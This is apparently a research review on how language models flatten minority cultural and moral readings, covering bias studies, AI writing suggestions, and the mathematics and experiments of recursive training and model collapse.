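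The multiple-choice questions were easy for several models in English. Llama 3.3 70B scored 99.0% and AfriqueQwen, a model adapted to African languages, scored 99.5%. With prompts entirely in Igbo, their scores fell to 46.1% and 74.4%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell by only 1.1 percentage points. The researchers also gave eight models 59 of the questions without answer options, and a native speaker judged the explanations. Most models' explanations rated poorly for accuracy and cultural detail even in English, and switching to Igbo mainly lowered the quality of their language.

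The gap between the two formats matters because people who publish explainers rarely ask a model multiple-choice questions. A model that can pick the Igbo account of a good death from a list may still write something generic when asked to explain it. Programs that grade such explanations may miss the problem. Uzor and colleagues found that automated ratings agreed with human ratings on language quality, but not on accuracy about Igbo culture.

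This test still can't measure how moral views vary within the Igbo tradition. The researchers revised or removed any question on which the Igbo reviewers disagreed. That is a sensible way to build an answer key, but it leaves out the questions that Igbo people dispute. The researchers also told models to answer as people from two Igbo states, Imo and Ebonyi, and compared their accuracy with and without these roles. A change in accuracy does not show whether the views a model expressed in the Ebonyi role are views that people in Ebonyi hold.

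### African characters and thinkers in chatbot answers

In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) studied what chatbots write when the prompt does not ask about a culture. Between September 2025 and February 2026, they collected 112 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. Of these, 96 were stories based on one of two openings, in which a character either gets out of bed or collects a school-leaving certificate. The researchers changed only the character's name, using 12 names that suggest different South African communities.

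Characters with Black African names often lived in townships or on the edges of cities, had little money, and came from families that had made sacrifices for them. Characters with Afrikaner men's names were more likely to have plans. In one ChatGPT story, Schalk has a timetable for the coming months that includes joining an engineering society, while Mthokozisi whispers an affirmation and carries a notebook of goals that sometimes feel impossible.

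McKenna and Tshuma argue that a story about family sacrifice presents community as an outsider would, as a burden or a charming custom, though it could also be read as a sympathetic picture of communal life. They base this on how the stories differ between names, which is stronger evidence than any interpretation of a single story. But they read the stories themselves, apparently without hiding the names, and the sample is small. They call their findings suggestive, not definitive.

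The other 16 answers were about development, including how African countries can achieve it. The chatbots described standard measures such as income, infrastructure and governance, and criticised some of the terms. None mentioned the theory, associated with the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney, that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment, and none mentioned Samir Amin, Frantz Fanon or Achille Mbembe. One answer, from Claude, mentioned the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo, but only to note that people debate the merits of aid.

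This is the clearest example here of an intellectual tradition missing from answers about the people who developed it. But the article does not report how often the chatbots named European or American thinkers. If they named hardly any, a general tendency to give checklists rather than name authors could explain part of the absence, though not why the checklists so closely follow the World Bank's approach. The study also concerns economic and political thought, so it can't show how the same chatbots would describe the disagreement between Menkiti and Gyekye.

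*An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes an assistant explicitly guided to adapt cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits, to ubuntu principles. The assistant consistently encouraged social connection, spiritual engagement and community activities, although its developers wanted more emphasis on collective responsibility. They use the singular when they describe the result as rooted in an "African worldview". An assistant can follow one account of ubuntu well without telling a user that Gyekye would give more weight to individual judgment.

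### Indigenous teachings

"Indigenous ethics" is an even broader category. The United Nations commonly estimates that there are more than 5,000 distinct Indigenous groups in about 90 countries. The United States alone recognises more than 570 tribal nations. A sentence beginning "Indigenous people believe" therefore covers more traditions than one about Christians, Muslims and Confucians together, and most Indigenous peoples have had no contact with one another for most of their history.

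People within these traditions also disagree with one another. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, are a confederacy of six nations in north-eastern North America. Many follow both the Great Law of Peace and the much newer Code of Handsome Lake, the teachings of a Seneca prophet whose visions began in 1799. Others reject the Code, partly because they see Christian influence in it. An explainer that mentions only the Great Law would omit this dispute, which has divided Haudenosaunee communities for generations.

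Some teachings lose much of their force when a writer turns them into general principles. In *Wisdom Sits in Places* (1996), the anthropologist Keith Basso describes how Western Apache people in Arizona attach moral stories to named places. When a younger relative has behaved badly, an elder may tell one of these stories without mentioning the behaviour. Seeing the place later reminds the relative of the story. The teaching depends on who tells the story, who hears it, and whether both know the land. A list of "Apache values" could include the moral of every story without showing how the Apache teach it.

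Communities also choose to keep some knowledge out of general circulation. Many North American peoples tell certain stories only in winter, and in many Aboriginal Australian communities some ceremonial knowledge belongs only to initiated men or only to women. Omitting this knowledge is not a flaw in a model, and a model that described a restricted ceremony accurately and in detail would be worse than one that could not describe it at all.

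People were inventing "Indigenous wisdom" long before language models existed. The best-known version of a speech about the environment by Chief Seattle, a nineteenth-century leader of the Suquamish and Duwamish peoples, is largely the work of the screenwriter Ted Perry, who wrote it for a film in the early 1970s. In it, the chief says he has seen buffalo shot from a passing train, though he lived on Puget Sound, far from the buffalo herds. People have quoted the text as his own words for decades. A model that attributes it to him may be repeating a human error that predates the AI-generated Bush Legend videos.

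None of the tests described here asked models about the ethics of a particular Indigenous nation. A first test could count how often a model names a particular people when asked about "Indigenous values", and how often it attributes the same few ideas, such as harmony with nature, to all Indigenous peoples. Checking anything more specific would require people from the nation concerned, who could also decide which questions are suitable for a public test.

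### Models that speak as members of a group

Some research on American identity groups suggests what such tests might find. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) told four models to speak as someone living in America with one of 16 identities, based on race, gender, age and disability. They compared the answers with those of 3,200 human participants, some of whom spoke for their own group and others who imitated another group.

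The models' answers were less varied than those of people in the group for nearly every identity, model and measure. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the researchers' five categories of answer, even over 100 attempts. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored. Human participants described more varied experiences, such as using two sets of pronouns or facing other people's ideas about who counts as non-binary.

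The evidence that models imitate outsiders was more mixed. Wang and colleagues used six measures and four models to make 24 comparisons for each identity on the question of what life is like for the group. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The pattern was not consistent for many other groups. Wang and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do, because training text rarely identifies its author but often names the people it is about.

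This could well apply to small Indigenous nations, about which outsiders have written most of the English text. But none of the study's 16 identities was Indigenous, and it did not test any moral tradition. Speaking as a 20-year-old American is a different task from explaining Haudenosaunee law. Researchers could still apply the study's method to a tradition, since it measures variety across many answers to the same open question, which the tests on Islamic law mostly did not.

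The researchers also tried to increase variety by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, a temperature of $T$ changes it to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Raising a model's temperature, which makes its word choices more random, is a poor substitute for a model that can identify the minority reading. If a model gives one continuation a probability of 90% and another 10%, a temperature of 1.4 raises the second to about 17%. But it also makes unlikely words of every kind more common, including ones that make no sense. At 1.4, GPT-4 began to produce gibberish, and its answers were still less varied than people's on all three measures based on meaning.

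Wang and colleagues blame the lack of variety partly on training that rewards likely text, an explanation with the same weakness as Sourati and colleagues'. They also suggest that later tuning made the two GPT models' output especially uniform. They expect newer models to have the same problem, but they ran the tests in mid-2023, so their data can't confirm it.

### Writing with a model's suggestions

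A model can also affect what people write about their own culture. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write short English texts about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, as well as an email asking for leave. About half wrote without suggestions. The others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key.

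The suggestions began with Western examples. The first food was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Participants rejected most suggestions, but suggested text still made up about half of what the Indian participants wrote and 42% of what the Americans wrote. The average similarity between Indian and American texts, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. The change was larger when only the Indians had suggestions than when only the Americans did, so Indian writing moved more towards American writing than the reverse.

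The Indian texts also became slightly more like one another. This is closer to flattening than the shift towards American writing is, because it concerns variety within a group. The Americans' texts became more alike too.

The essays on Diwali come closest to ethics. One participant who wrote without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. An essay written with suggestions mentioned lamps, new clothes and gifts, and described "a time filled with happiness and warmth". This is accurate, but it could describe many holidays. In an essay on *dharma*, a Hindu term for duty and right conduct, suggestions might similarly replace specific obligations with general advice about being a good person.

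This remains speculative, because the participants did not write about ethics. Agarwal and colleagues meant the leave email to reveal underlying values. A program that guessed whether an Indian or an American had written the email was right 83% of the time when participants wrote without suggestions and 60% of the time when they had them. But common suggestions for the email included stock phrases such as "finds you well", so the emails may have become more alike without any change in values.

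There was also little evidence that suggestions changed what people chose to write about; they seem to have had more effect on how people described their subjects. Indian participants wrote about Christmas in 12.5% of their festival essays without suggestions and 13.9% with them. Sushi appeared in three of their food essays with suggestions and in none without, too few to establish a change in preferences.

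Knowledgeable insiders can produce the narrowed text themselves, which matters for both how it is written and how it gets published. A reader who sees an Indian author's name on an essay about Diwali has good reason to trust it, and an AI detector may have difficulty with a text written half by a person and half by a model.

### Default answers and answers on request

A model that omits a reading by default may still describe it well when asked. McKenna and Tshuma say that chatbots can write about African thinkers on request, but did not test it. In the studies of Islamic law, chatbots could describe different opinions about music when asked for them. A current model can very likely summarise Xunzi's view of human nature. This ability counts against the claim that models have lost such readings, but it does not show that the readings appear in ordinary answers.

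*Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on this gap. In one study it describes, models recognised that countries differ in their values but often failed to adjust their advice. In another, models tended to give only one answer where several were correct. For instance, a model might answer only "chopsticks" when asked which utensils Chinese people usually use, although they also use spoons and forks. Presenting Mencius's views as the whole of Confucian ethics would be the same kind of mistake.

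A small amount of context can change a model's default. When Agarwal and colleagues tried out their writing assistant, it switched to Indian suggestions once the text mentioned something Indian. McKenna and Tshuma saw a similar change when they tried their own names in ChatGPT. With no information about McKenna, ChatGPT put "Sioux McKenna" in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When she was logged in to her account, it accurately made the character a South African researcher working on students' theses.

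A Confucian scholar who uses a model to draft an article can ask for Xunzi, Wang Yangming and the objections to virtue ethics. Someone who wants a quick list of ten ethical traditions may not know to ask about these disagreements, so their article will depend much more on what the model writes by default. Nobody knows what share of published explainers comes from each kind of author, but quick, cheap articles are the easiest kind to produce in large numbers with a model.

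Researchers could measure this gap with the same two questions as for Islamic law, one open and one that names the reading. If a model mentioned Xunzi in 10% of its short introductions to Confucian ethics but described him correctly 95% of the time when asked about him, the problem would be that it omits him by default, and a standing instruction to mention major disagreements might fix much of it. If the model mentioned the Haudenosaunee dispute in 2% of its answers and described it correctly only 30% of the time when asked, the same instruction could produce confident mistakes. The model would need better sources, and the Haudenosaunee might not want to provide them.

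## What the mathematics of recursive training predicts for minority readings

Recursive training means training a new model partly on text that earlier models wrote. Much of what researchers know about its long-run effects comes from mathematics, because training a long series of large models would cost too much. The calculations cover only the training step, and show how a reading's share would change from one generation of models to the next under stated assumptions.

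### A tradition with four readings

In a hypothetical tradition, teachers disagree about whether a promise to a dying parent binds the children. Each document on the question gives one of four readings. The promise always binds in 70% of the documents, binds unless keeping it would harm someone in 20%, binds only if witnesses heard it in 9%, and never binds in 1%.

The tradition has four readings, but most documents give the same one. The effective number of readings takes this into account:

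$$\text{effective number} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of reading $i$. Four equally common readings would give 4, and a single reading with all the documents would give 1. Here the squares add up to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.0081 + 0.0001 = 0.5382, so the effective number is 1.86.

The sum of squares is also the chance that two random documents give the same reading. The chance that they differ, $H = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, is about 0.46 and measures diversity. Neither $H$ nor the effective number is sensitive to the rarest reading. If every document that gives the rarest reading switched to the most common one, the effective number would fall only from 1.86 to 1.81, so the rarest reading's share needs tracking separately.

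### Sampling loss

Suppose a model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new documents, and the next model trains on those alone. Each document has a 1% chance of giving the rarest reading, so the chance that none of them does is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. In that case the rarest reading is missing from the next model's training data, and that model can't pass it on. The 9% reading has less than one chance in 10,000 of vanishing in the same step.

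Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the general rule that a word with frequency $p$ is missing from a batch of $M$ generated words with probability $(1-p)^M$. He shows that the process is the same as the Wright–Fisher model, which geneticists use to study how gene variants spread or disappear by chance in a finite population. The expected share of a rare form does not change, but a form that reaches zero cannot return. In the example, the rarest reading has no documents in 37% of cases and an average share of about 1.6% in the rest, so its overall average is 1%.

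Diversity does fall on average. If $K$ of the $N$ new documents give a reading with share $p$, the new share $K/N$ has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/N$. Its expected square is therefore $p^2 + p(1-p)/N$. Adding this up over all the readings gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i'^2\Big] = \sum_i p_i^2 + \frac{1-\sum_i p_i^2}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[H'] = H\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

With 100 documents, expected diversity shrinks by 1% per generation and halves after 69 generations. If the process continued for long enough, only one reading would remain. Each reading's chance of being the one that remains equals its starting share, so a reading that starts at 1% has a 1% chance.

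A reading's survival depends more on the number of documents that give it than on its percentage. The chance that a rare reading vanishes in one step is approximately $e^{-Np}$, where $Np$ is the expected number of new documents that give it. That chance is 37% when one such document is expected, 5% when three are, and less than one in 20,000 when ten are. In a tradition with 2,000 documents, a reading found in 1% of them is therefore safe for a long time, but a reading found in only two is not.

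Human copying has the same weakness. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) points out that any sampling process loses rare items. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, mentions Basilides, an early Christian teacher whose views are known only from writings that denounced them.

### When old documents stay

New text on the web does not replace everything that came before. Suppose instead that the original 100 documents stay and each new model trains on everything written so far, then adds 100 documents of its own. Before step $t$ there are $Nt$ documents, and afterwards there are $N(t+1)$. A reading with share $p$ in the old pool and $K/N$ in the new batch ends up with share

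$$p' = \frac{t\,p + K/N}{t+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' - p = \frac{K/N - p}{t+1}.$$

The random error in the new batch counts for only $1/(t+1)$ of the total, and its variance shrinks by the square of that. The same argument as before then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[H'] = H\left(1-\frac{1}{N(t+1)^2}\right).$$

Even after infinitely many steps, the total loss is at most $\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac14+\frac19+\frac1{16}+\dots\right)$, or about $0.645/N$. For 100 documents, that is at most 0.645% of the original diversity, less than the loss from a single generation of replacement.

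Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved a closely related result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each model in their chain generates data for the next. If $d$ is the number of inputs, $T$ the number of data points per generation and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, the test error of the $n$th model is

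$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n \quad\text{(replacement)}, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \quad\text{(accumulation)}.$$

The error grows without limit under replacement, but under accumulation it never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.645, times the error of the first model. The 1 is the error from the original data, and the 0.645 is everything that later generations add, as in the invented tradition. Keeping the old data matters because the error still grows, though only logarithmically, when ever larger batches of new machine-written data replace it.

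Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the bound to a broad family of statistical models for large datasets. They also simulated models that each train on a random sample from the accumulated pool, which is closer to what a developer does with a web crawl. The error was higher than when models used the whole pool but far lower than under replacement, and they could not tell whether it would level off. Such sampling is much less dangerous to a rare reading than replacement, because documents left out of one model's sample stay in the pool for the next.

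Accumulation protects diversity as a whole better than it protects any one rare reading. In the invented tradition, the long-run share of the rarest reading has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. The share can't reach zero because the original document survives, but an unlucky run could reduce it to a small fraction of its original value.

### Sharpening

So far, each model has reproduced the proportions in its training text. The tests of chatbots suggest that some models instead give the commonest answer too often. One simple way to represent this sharpening is to raise each share to a power above 1 and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%:

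$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1.5}}{\sum_j p_j^{1.5}}.$$

This is the temperature formula with $T = 2/3$, applied to whole readings instead of words. After one step, the shares are about 83.3%, 12.7%, 3.8% and 0.14%, and the effective number of readings falls from 1.86 to 1.41. The most common reading goes from 70 times as common as the rarest to 586 times. If the next model trains only on this text and sharpens the distribution again, the shares become 93.5%, 5.6%, 0.9% and less than 0.01%.

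With enough documents, sampling loss becomes negligible, but even a million documents from the same model would show the same shift from sharpening. Sharpening also consistently increases the share of whichever reading is already most common, whereas sampling loss does not consistently favour any reading. Sharpening is therefore the more plausible way for a well-documented reading, such as Xunzi's view of human nature, to become rare.

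The exponent of 1.5 is only an illustration. Tuning on human ratings could produce a much stronger effect, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). In its analysis of a choice between two answers, a perfectly tuned model multiplies each answer's original probability by the share of people who prefer it raised to the power $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often and 60% of people prefer one of them. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tuned model gives that answer about 98% of the time.

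Raters may also favour an answer because it sounds familiar, a tendency that *Verbalized Sampling* identifies as a major cause of lost diversity. If most raters have heard only one reading of a tradition, that reading could gain a further advantage. But a preference for familiar phrasing is different from a preference for a familiar reading, so a tuned model might repeat stock phrases and still cover the disagreement between readings.

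Measurements of models vary widely. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts called for an even choice among options, tuned models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. An exponent of 1.5 can't represent this behaviour, because it would leave an even choice even. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models can also be more varied than their target. An exponent below 1 would represent that case, in which rare readings become more common.

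Accumulation slows sharpening but does not stop it if all the new text is machine-written. In the invented tradition, ten generations of accumulation bring the shares to about 91.6%, 6.4%, 1.9% and 0.12%. Under replacement, the most common reading passes 91.6% in two generations. Each new batch is more lopsided than the pool it joins, so the pool keeps becoming more lopsided, but more slowly as it grows. The bound that Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved does not apply here because the errors in their machine-made data are random noise, equally likely to go either way, while sharpening always moves the pool in the same direction.

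*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports a similar pattern when a biased filter is used to select which generated data to keep. In its simulations of a mixture of unequal groups, the smallest group lost share even when new data was added to the old. When new data replaced the old, that group disappeared with samples of 100 and 300.

### How human writing sets a floor

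People also go on writing. Let $m$ be the machine share for this subject. Suppose each new model trains on a corpus in which the previous model wrote a fraction $m$ of the text, and people wrote the rest in the original proportions $p$. If $q_t$ is the set of shares in one generation's corpus and $S$ is the sharpening step, the next corpus has shares

$$q_{t+1} = (1-m)\,p + m\,S(q_t).$$

Since the machine-written part can't be negative, a reading always keeps at least $(1-m)$ of its original share. The 1% reading never falls below 0.65% when $m$ is 0.35, or below 0.1% when $m$ is 0.9. Repeating the calculation until the shares stop changing gives the following results.

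| Machine share | Always binds | Unless it harms someone | Only with witnesses | Never binds | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% | 1.86 |
| 10% | 71.5% | 19.2% | 8.4% | 0.91% | 1.80 |
| 35% | 76.7% | 16.0% | 6.6% | 0.68% | 1.62 |
| 50% | 81.3% | 12.9% | 5.3% | 0.52% | 1.47 |
| 90% | 96.6% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 1.07 |

The shares above describe the training text. The models' answers are narrower, because each model gives the most common reading more often than its training text does. A model trained only on human writing gives that reading 83.3% of the time. At a machine share of 35%, the figure rises to 89.2%. Most of the total narrowing at that share comes from the way a single model writes, and recursive training adds less than half as much. At a machine share of 90%, the figure is about 99.5%, and recursive training accounts for more of the narrowing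 than the single model does.

A high machine share can also make an even split uneven. Suppose two readings each have half of the human-written documents, as two equally respected schools of law might. With an exponent of 1.5, a small chance imbalance in the corpus fades if the machine share is below two-thirds and grows if it is above. At a machine share of 90%, the reading that happens to fall behind ends up with about 7% of the corpus, although people still write about both equally often.

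If the machine-written share of text about a tradition matches the estimates for English pages as a whole, about a tenth to a third, the 10% and 35% rows of the table suggest mild entrenchment. The machine-written share is likely to be higher if people have written little about the tradition, as the volunteers' estimates for small-language Wikipedias also suggest. But a tradition that attracts few human writers may also attract few people who want to publish machine-written pages about it.

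*LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes several results about how much human data a model needs. They seem to conflict, but they concern different models and define failure differently. One finds that the best estimates of an average come from giving human data about 62% of the weight. Another finds that training stays stable if the ratio of machine-made to human data is below a threshold, and a third finds that even a very small machine share can cause collapse. The rarest reading in the invented tradition has no safe threshold, because its floor falls in direct proportion as the machine share rises.

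### When people choose the cheaper source

The floor holds only if people keep writing about the readings in the original proportions. They may stop doing so if they learn about the tradition from chatbots. Peterson calls the result "knowledge collapse", a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for.

In his simulation, 25 people repeatedly decide whether to learn something and from which source. A bell-shaped curve represents the truth, and its long tails represent rare knowledge. Anyone who pays the full price gets a random draw from the whole curve. The AI source costs less, but its draws come only from the middle. Public knowledge is an estimate of the curve based on the 100 most recent draws. People earn more when their draw brings public knowledge closer to the truth, and they use past earnings to judge which source is worth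 paying for.

Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI had no price advantage, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was half price. He describes the last gap as 3.2 times the first, though 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09. Either way, public knowledge was further from the truth when AI was cheaper, even though nobody had to use it.

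In the simulation, the gap was smaller when people quickly noticed that draws from the whole curve had become more valuable, and it was minimal when the AI source left out only extremely rare knowledge. Public knowledge lost its tails even without a change of generations, but it kept getting worse only when new generations mistook the existing public knowledge for the full range and searched only within it.

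A student of the invented tradition faces a similar choice between a long commentary and a free summary. Someone who knows that the summary omits the fourth reading can look for it, and a scholar may build a career on it. A beginner who has never heard of it has no reason to pay for the commentary. But Peterson assumes that the AI source is narrow, so his results can't show that real chatbots are. He also assumes that people profit from correcting public knowledge, but many people learn their ethics from parents, teachers and religious leaders for reasons that have little to do with price.

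### What "model collapse" means

Public discussions of these dangers usually use the term model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. They published a well-known version of the work in *Nature* in 2024. They distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses information about the rare parts of its data, from late collapse, in which it blends distinct parts together and ends up bearing little resemblance to the original. They attributed collapse to errors from finite samples, from models that cannot represent the data exactly, and from imperfect training. The sampling loss in the worked example is the first kind.

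Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of "model collapse" in 28 papers. In some, collapse is a rise in a model's average error on human data, which may be slight, catastrophic or unlimited. In others, it is the loss of variety, of distinct groups in the data, or of rare items. One definition is the appearance of things that were never in the original data, and another is a change in how much a model gains from additional data.

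Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

The definition of collapse matters for minority readings because the average error can hide their loss. Suppose a model gives the 1% reading only 0.1% of the time and gives the most common reading the difference. Its average error in predicting which reading appears, measured by the same logarithmic loss as in pretraining, rises by only about 1.7%. The minority reading has lost nine-tenths of its share, but this does not count as collapse under the definition that requires error to grow without limit.

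Averages over many possible histories can mislead in a similar way. Under replacement, the expected share of the rarest reading stays at 1% forever, though in 99% of histories it eventually disappears. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining model collapse by the probability that a single chain of models goes wrong, since developers in practice run only one. The same reasoning applies to a tradition, because it also has only one history.

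Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic or unlimited growth in error is unlikely in practice, because developers use growing datasets in which human text remains. They still expect models to lose some rare data, but say it is unclear how much and how quickly. They note that such losses often affect particular groups most. The dispute over catastrophic collapse therefore does not settle the extent or speed of this loss, which is the question most relevant to minority readings.

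By one estimate, total collapse through sampling would take so long that people could train trillions of models before noticing it. That estimate assumes about a quadrillion tokens of public text. A small tradition may have only a few hundred documents, and its rarest reading may appear in only one or two of them, so the tradition could lose that reading long before the web as a whole showed any sign of collapse.

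### Assumptions that real training breaks

Several companies train models on overlapping human and machine-written sources, rather than in a single chain where each model learns only from the one before. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models and concludes that collapse depends on whether errors from an unstable source can reach a model. A model trained entirely on machine-made data can avoid collapse if the model that produced the data had stable sources. By this reasoning, learning about a tradition from another model's text need not lead to collapse, though the model will still repeat that text's omissions.

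People also choose which machine-written text to publish, and Riis separates this selection from random loss. If publication follows what models already tend to produce, the text loses structure over time. If publishers reward quality, correctness or novelty, more of that structure survives. He warns that in open-ended prose, selection may reinforce patterns that society or editors already favour. An editor who rejects every article that omits the witness rule would counteract the sharpening, but one who prefers simple answers would add to it. His proofs concern simple models that predict each word from the few before it, and he does not claim that modern language models follow the same equations.

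The calculations also treat each document as an independent draw. A website that generates 1,000 articles from one prompt may supply little more variety than a single article, so the risk of sampling loss can be higher than the page count suggests. Developers remove duplicates and give some sources extra weight, which changes both the number of documents and the share written by machines. They may still have web crawls from before ChatGPT, which would keep the original human documents available even if the pages went offline.

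Loss is also less permanent in practice than in the simplified models. A community may preserve the fourth reading in speech, in unscanned books, or in another language, and someone can publish it again. A language model might also reconstruct it from related ideas, though the reconstruction wouldn't show how much support the reading had.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that each document gives only one reading. If every machine-written explainer listed all four readings and roughly how common they are, none would be at risk of vanishing. A model that instead wrote "children must always keep a promise to a dying parent" in nearly every article would sharpen the shares far more than an exponent of 1.5 does.

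## Experiments that train models on model output

Experiments on recursive training concern the last step of the loop, in which the next model trains on machine-written text. No published experiment of this kind appears to have used text about a moral tradition. The experiments used tweets, Wikipedia articles, short biographies and children's stories instead. Most fine-tuned small models, meaning they continued training a finished model on a small set of new texts.

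### Early results

In a language-model experiment that Shumailov and co-authors published in *Nature* in 2024, a model with 125 million parameters continued passages from Wikipedia articles, and the next model trained on the continuations. Over the generations, the models became worse at predicting human-written test text, as measured by perplexity. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the human text in the training data.

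Yanzhu Guo and co-authors measured variety directly in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2024). Over successive generations, the models' texts became less varied in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning, especially in tasks that call for creativity. Neither experiment tracked particular ideas. Whether a model mentions Xunzi when writing about Confucian ethics, for example, could change independently of how varied its prose is.

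### Why some texts lose more than others

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, used a less extreme set-up that added new human text in each generation. The first model trained on 8,000 human-written texts. In each later generation, a fresh model trained on 4,000 texts from a pool that kept everything added so far. The pool then gained another 4,000 texts, a mix of that model's output and new human writing. Each chain ran for 20 generations, and the base model was drawn each time from four models with one to two billion parameters.

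On a set of ordinary tweets, there was almost no change when one-sixteenth of the new text was machine-written. At one-eighth and then one-quarter, the generated tweets declined further in quality, as graded by a larger model, and in semantic diversity, the average difference in meaning between pairs of texts. The losses levelled off once half the new text was machine-written. Estimates of the machine-written share of English web pages range from about a tenth to a third, which includes shares at which these tweets began to deteriorate. Other collections behaved differently, so this is not a general threshold. One set of Reddit posts lost both quality and diversity, while another set and a collection of US senators' tweets lost little. Wikipedia paragraphs lost the most at intermediate machine-written shares.

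To find out why, Kovač and colleagues divided four of the collections into 800 clusters of similar texts. They ran two chains on each cluster, one with one-eighth machine-generated text and the other with one-quarter. They then used regression to see which properties of the human text predicted the losses.

Lexical diversity, meaning how little the texts' wording overlaps, was the most consistent predictor of losses. It had a significant effect in 11 of 18 regressions, and in each of them greater diversity went with greater losses. Losses were smaller when the human text was of higher quality. Semantic diversity also appeared to reduce losses, but less consistently. When the researchers combined all the clusters, semantic diversity predicted smaller losses of quality but had no significant effect on losses of diversity.

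If these results carried over, a tradition whose writers express similar views in many different ways would be more vulnerable than one whose writers disagree in a shared vocabulary. Islamic legal manuals may be closer to the second kind, since jurists of rival schools use many of the same technical terms. In the combined data, losses were also larger when the texts formed a single central cloud on a map of meanings, which might suggest that distinct schools of thought survive better than scattered individual opinions. However, these are correlations among clusters of tweets, posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, and a school of law is much more organised than such clusters.

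### A small subject inside a large corpus

A real training set covers millions of subjects, so what happens to a tradition might depend on the rest of the corpus as well as on the text about it. Kovač and colleagues tested a version of this by combining clusters from three domains, Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter, into 200 mixed sets. They trained models on each set and asked them to write equal numbers of texts in each domain's style. They then checked whether each domain's losses depended on the properties of its own human texts or on those of the other two.

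Only three of the 21 significant effects crossed from one domain to another. The analysis included 72 possible cross-domain effects and 36 within a domain. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four significant cross-domain effects, so the results are not good evidence that the domains influenced one another.

Given this independence, a model's account of a small tradition such as Yoruba ethics would depend mostly on the properties of the writing about it, probably including the share written by machines. Many poor machine-written travel blogs would do little harm to that account, but plentiful, varied human writing on other subjects would not protect it either.

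The experiment is only loosely analogous to web text about moral traditions. Its three domains supplied equal amounts of text, whereas pages on Yoruba ethics make up a tiny fraction of any web crawl. A tweet also looks very different from a Wikipedia paragraph, and the instructions specified which the model should write. An explainer on Yoruba ethics looks much like one on Stoicism, so a model could more easily carry habits from one to the other. The researchers also did not vary the share of machine-written text in one domain while holding it constant in the others. Doing so would test the influence of that text more directly.

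### Shifts in political position

The experiment closest to a test of rival readings concerns politics. Kovač and colleagues used a language model to label the senators' tweets as left-wing or right-wing. They made five training sets, in which left-wing tweets made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the text, and ran a chain on each.

Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing tweets became rarer in the generated text and neutral ones more common, while the share of moderately partisan tweets stayed about the same. The tweets mostly remained political. When the human text leaned heavily to either side, the chain reduced the lean, but a moderate left-wing lean grew stronger and a moderate right-wing lean turned into a left-wing one.

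The reversal is the most interesting result for moral traditions, because neither sampling loss nor sharpening consistently favours a minority position. The base models' own tendencies may have pulled the text away from the majority position in the training set. If that also happens with ethics, a dominant-culture framing could spread even in a corpus where most writers avoid it. But the same language model labelled the human tweets and judged the generated ones, so a bias in that model could have affected the result.

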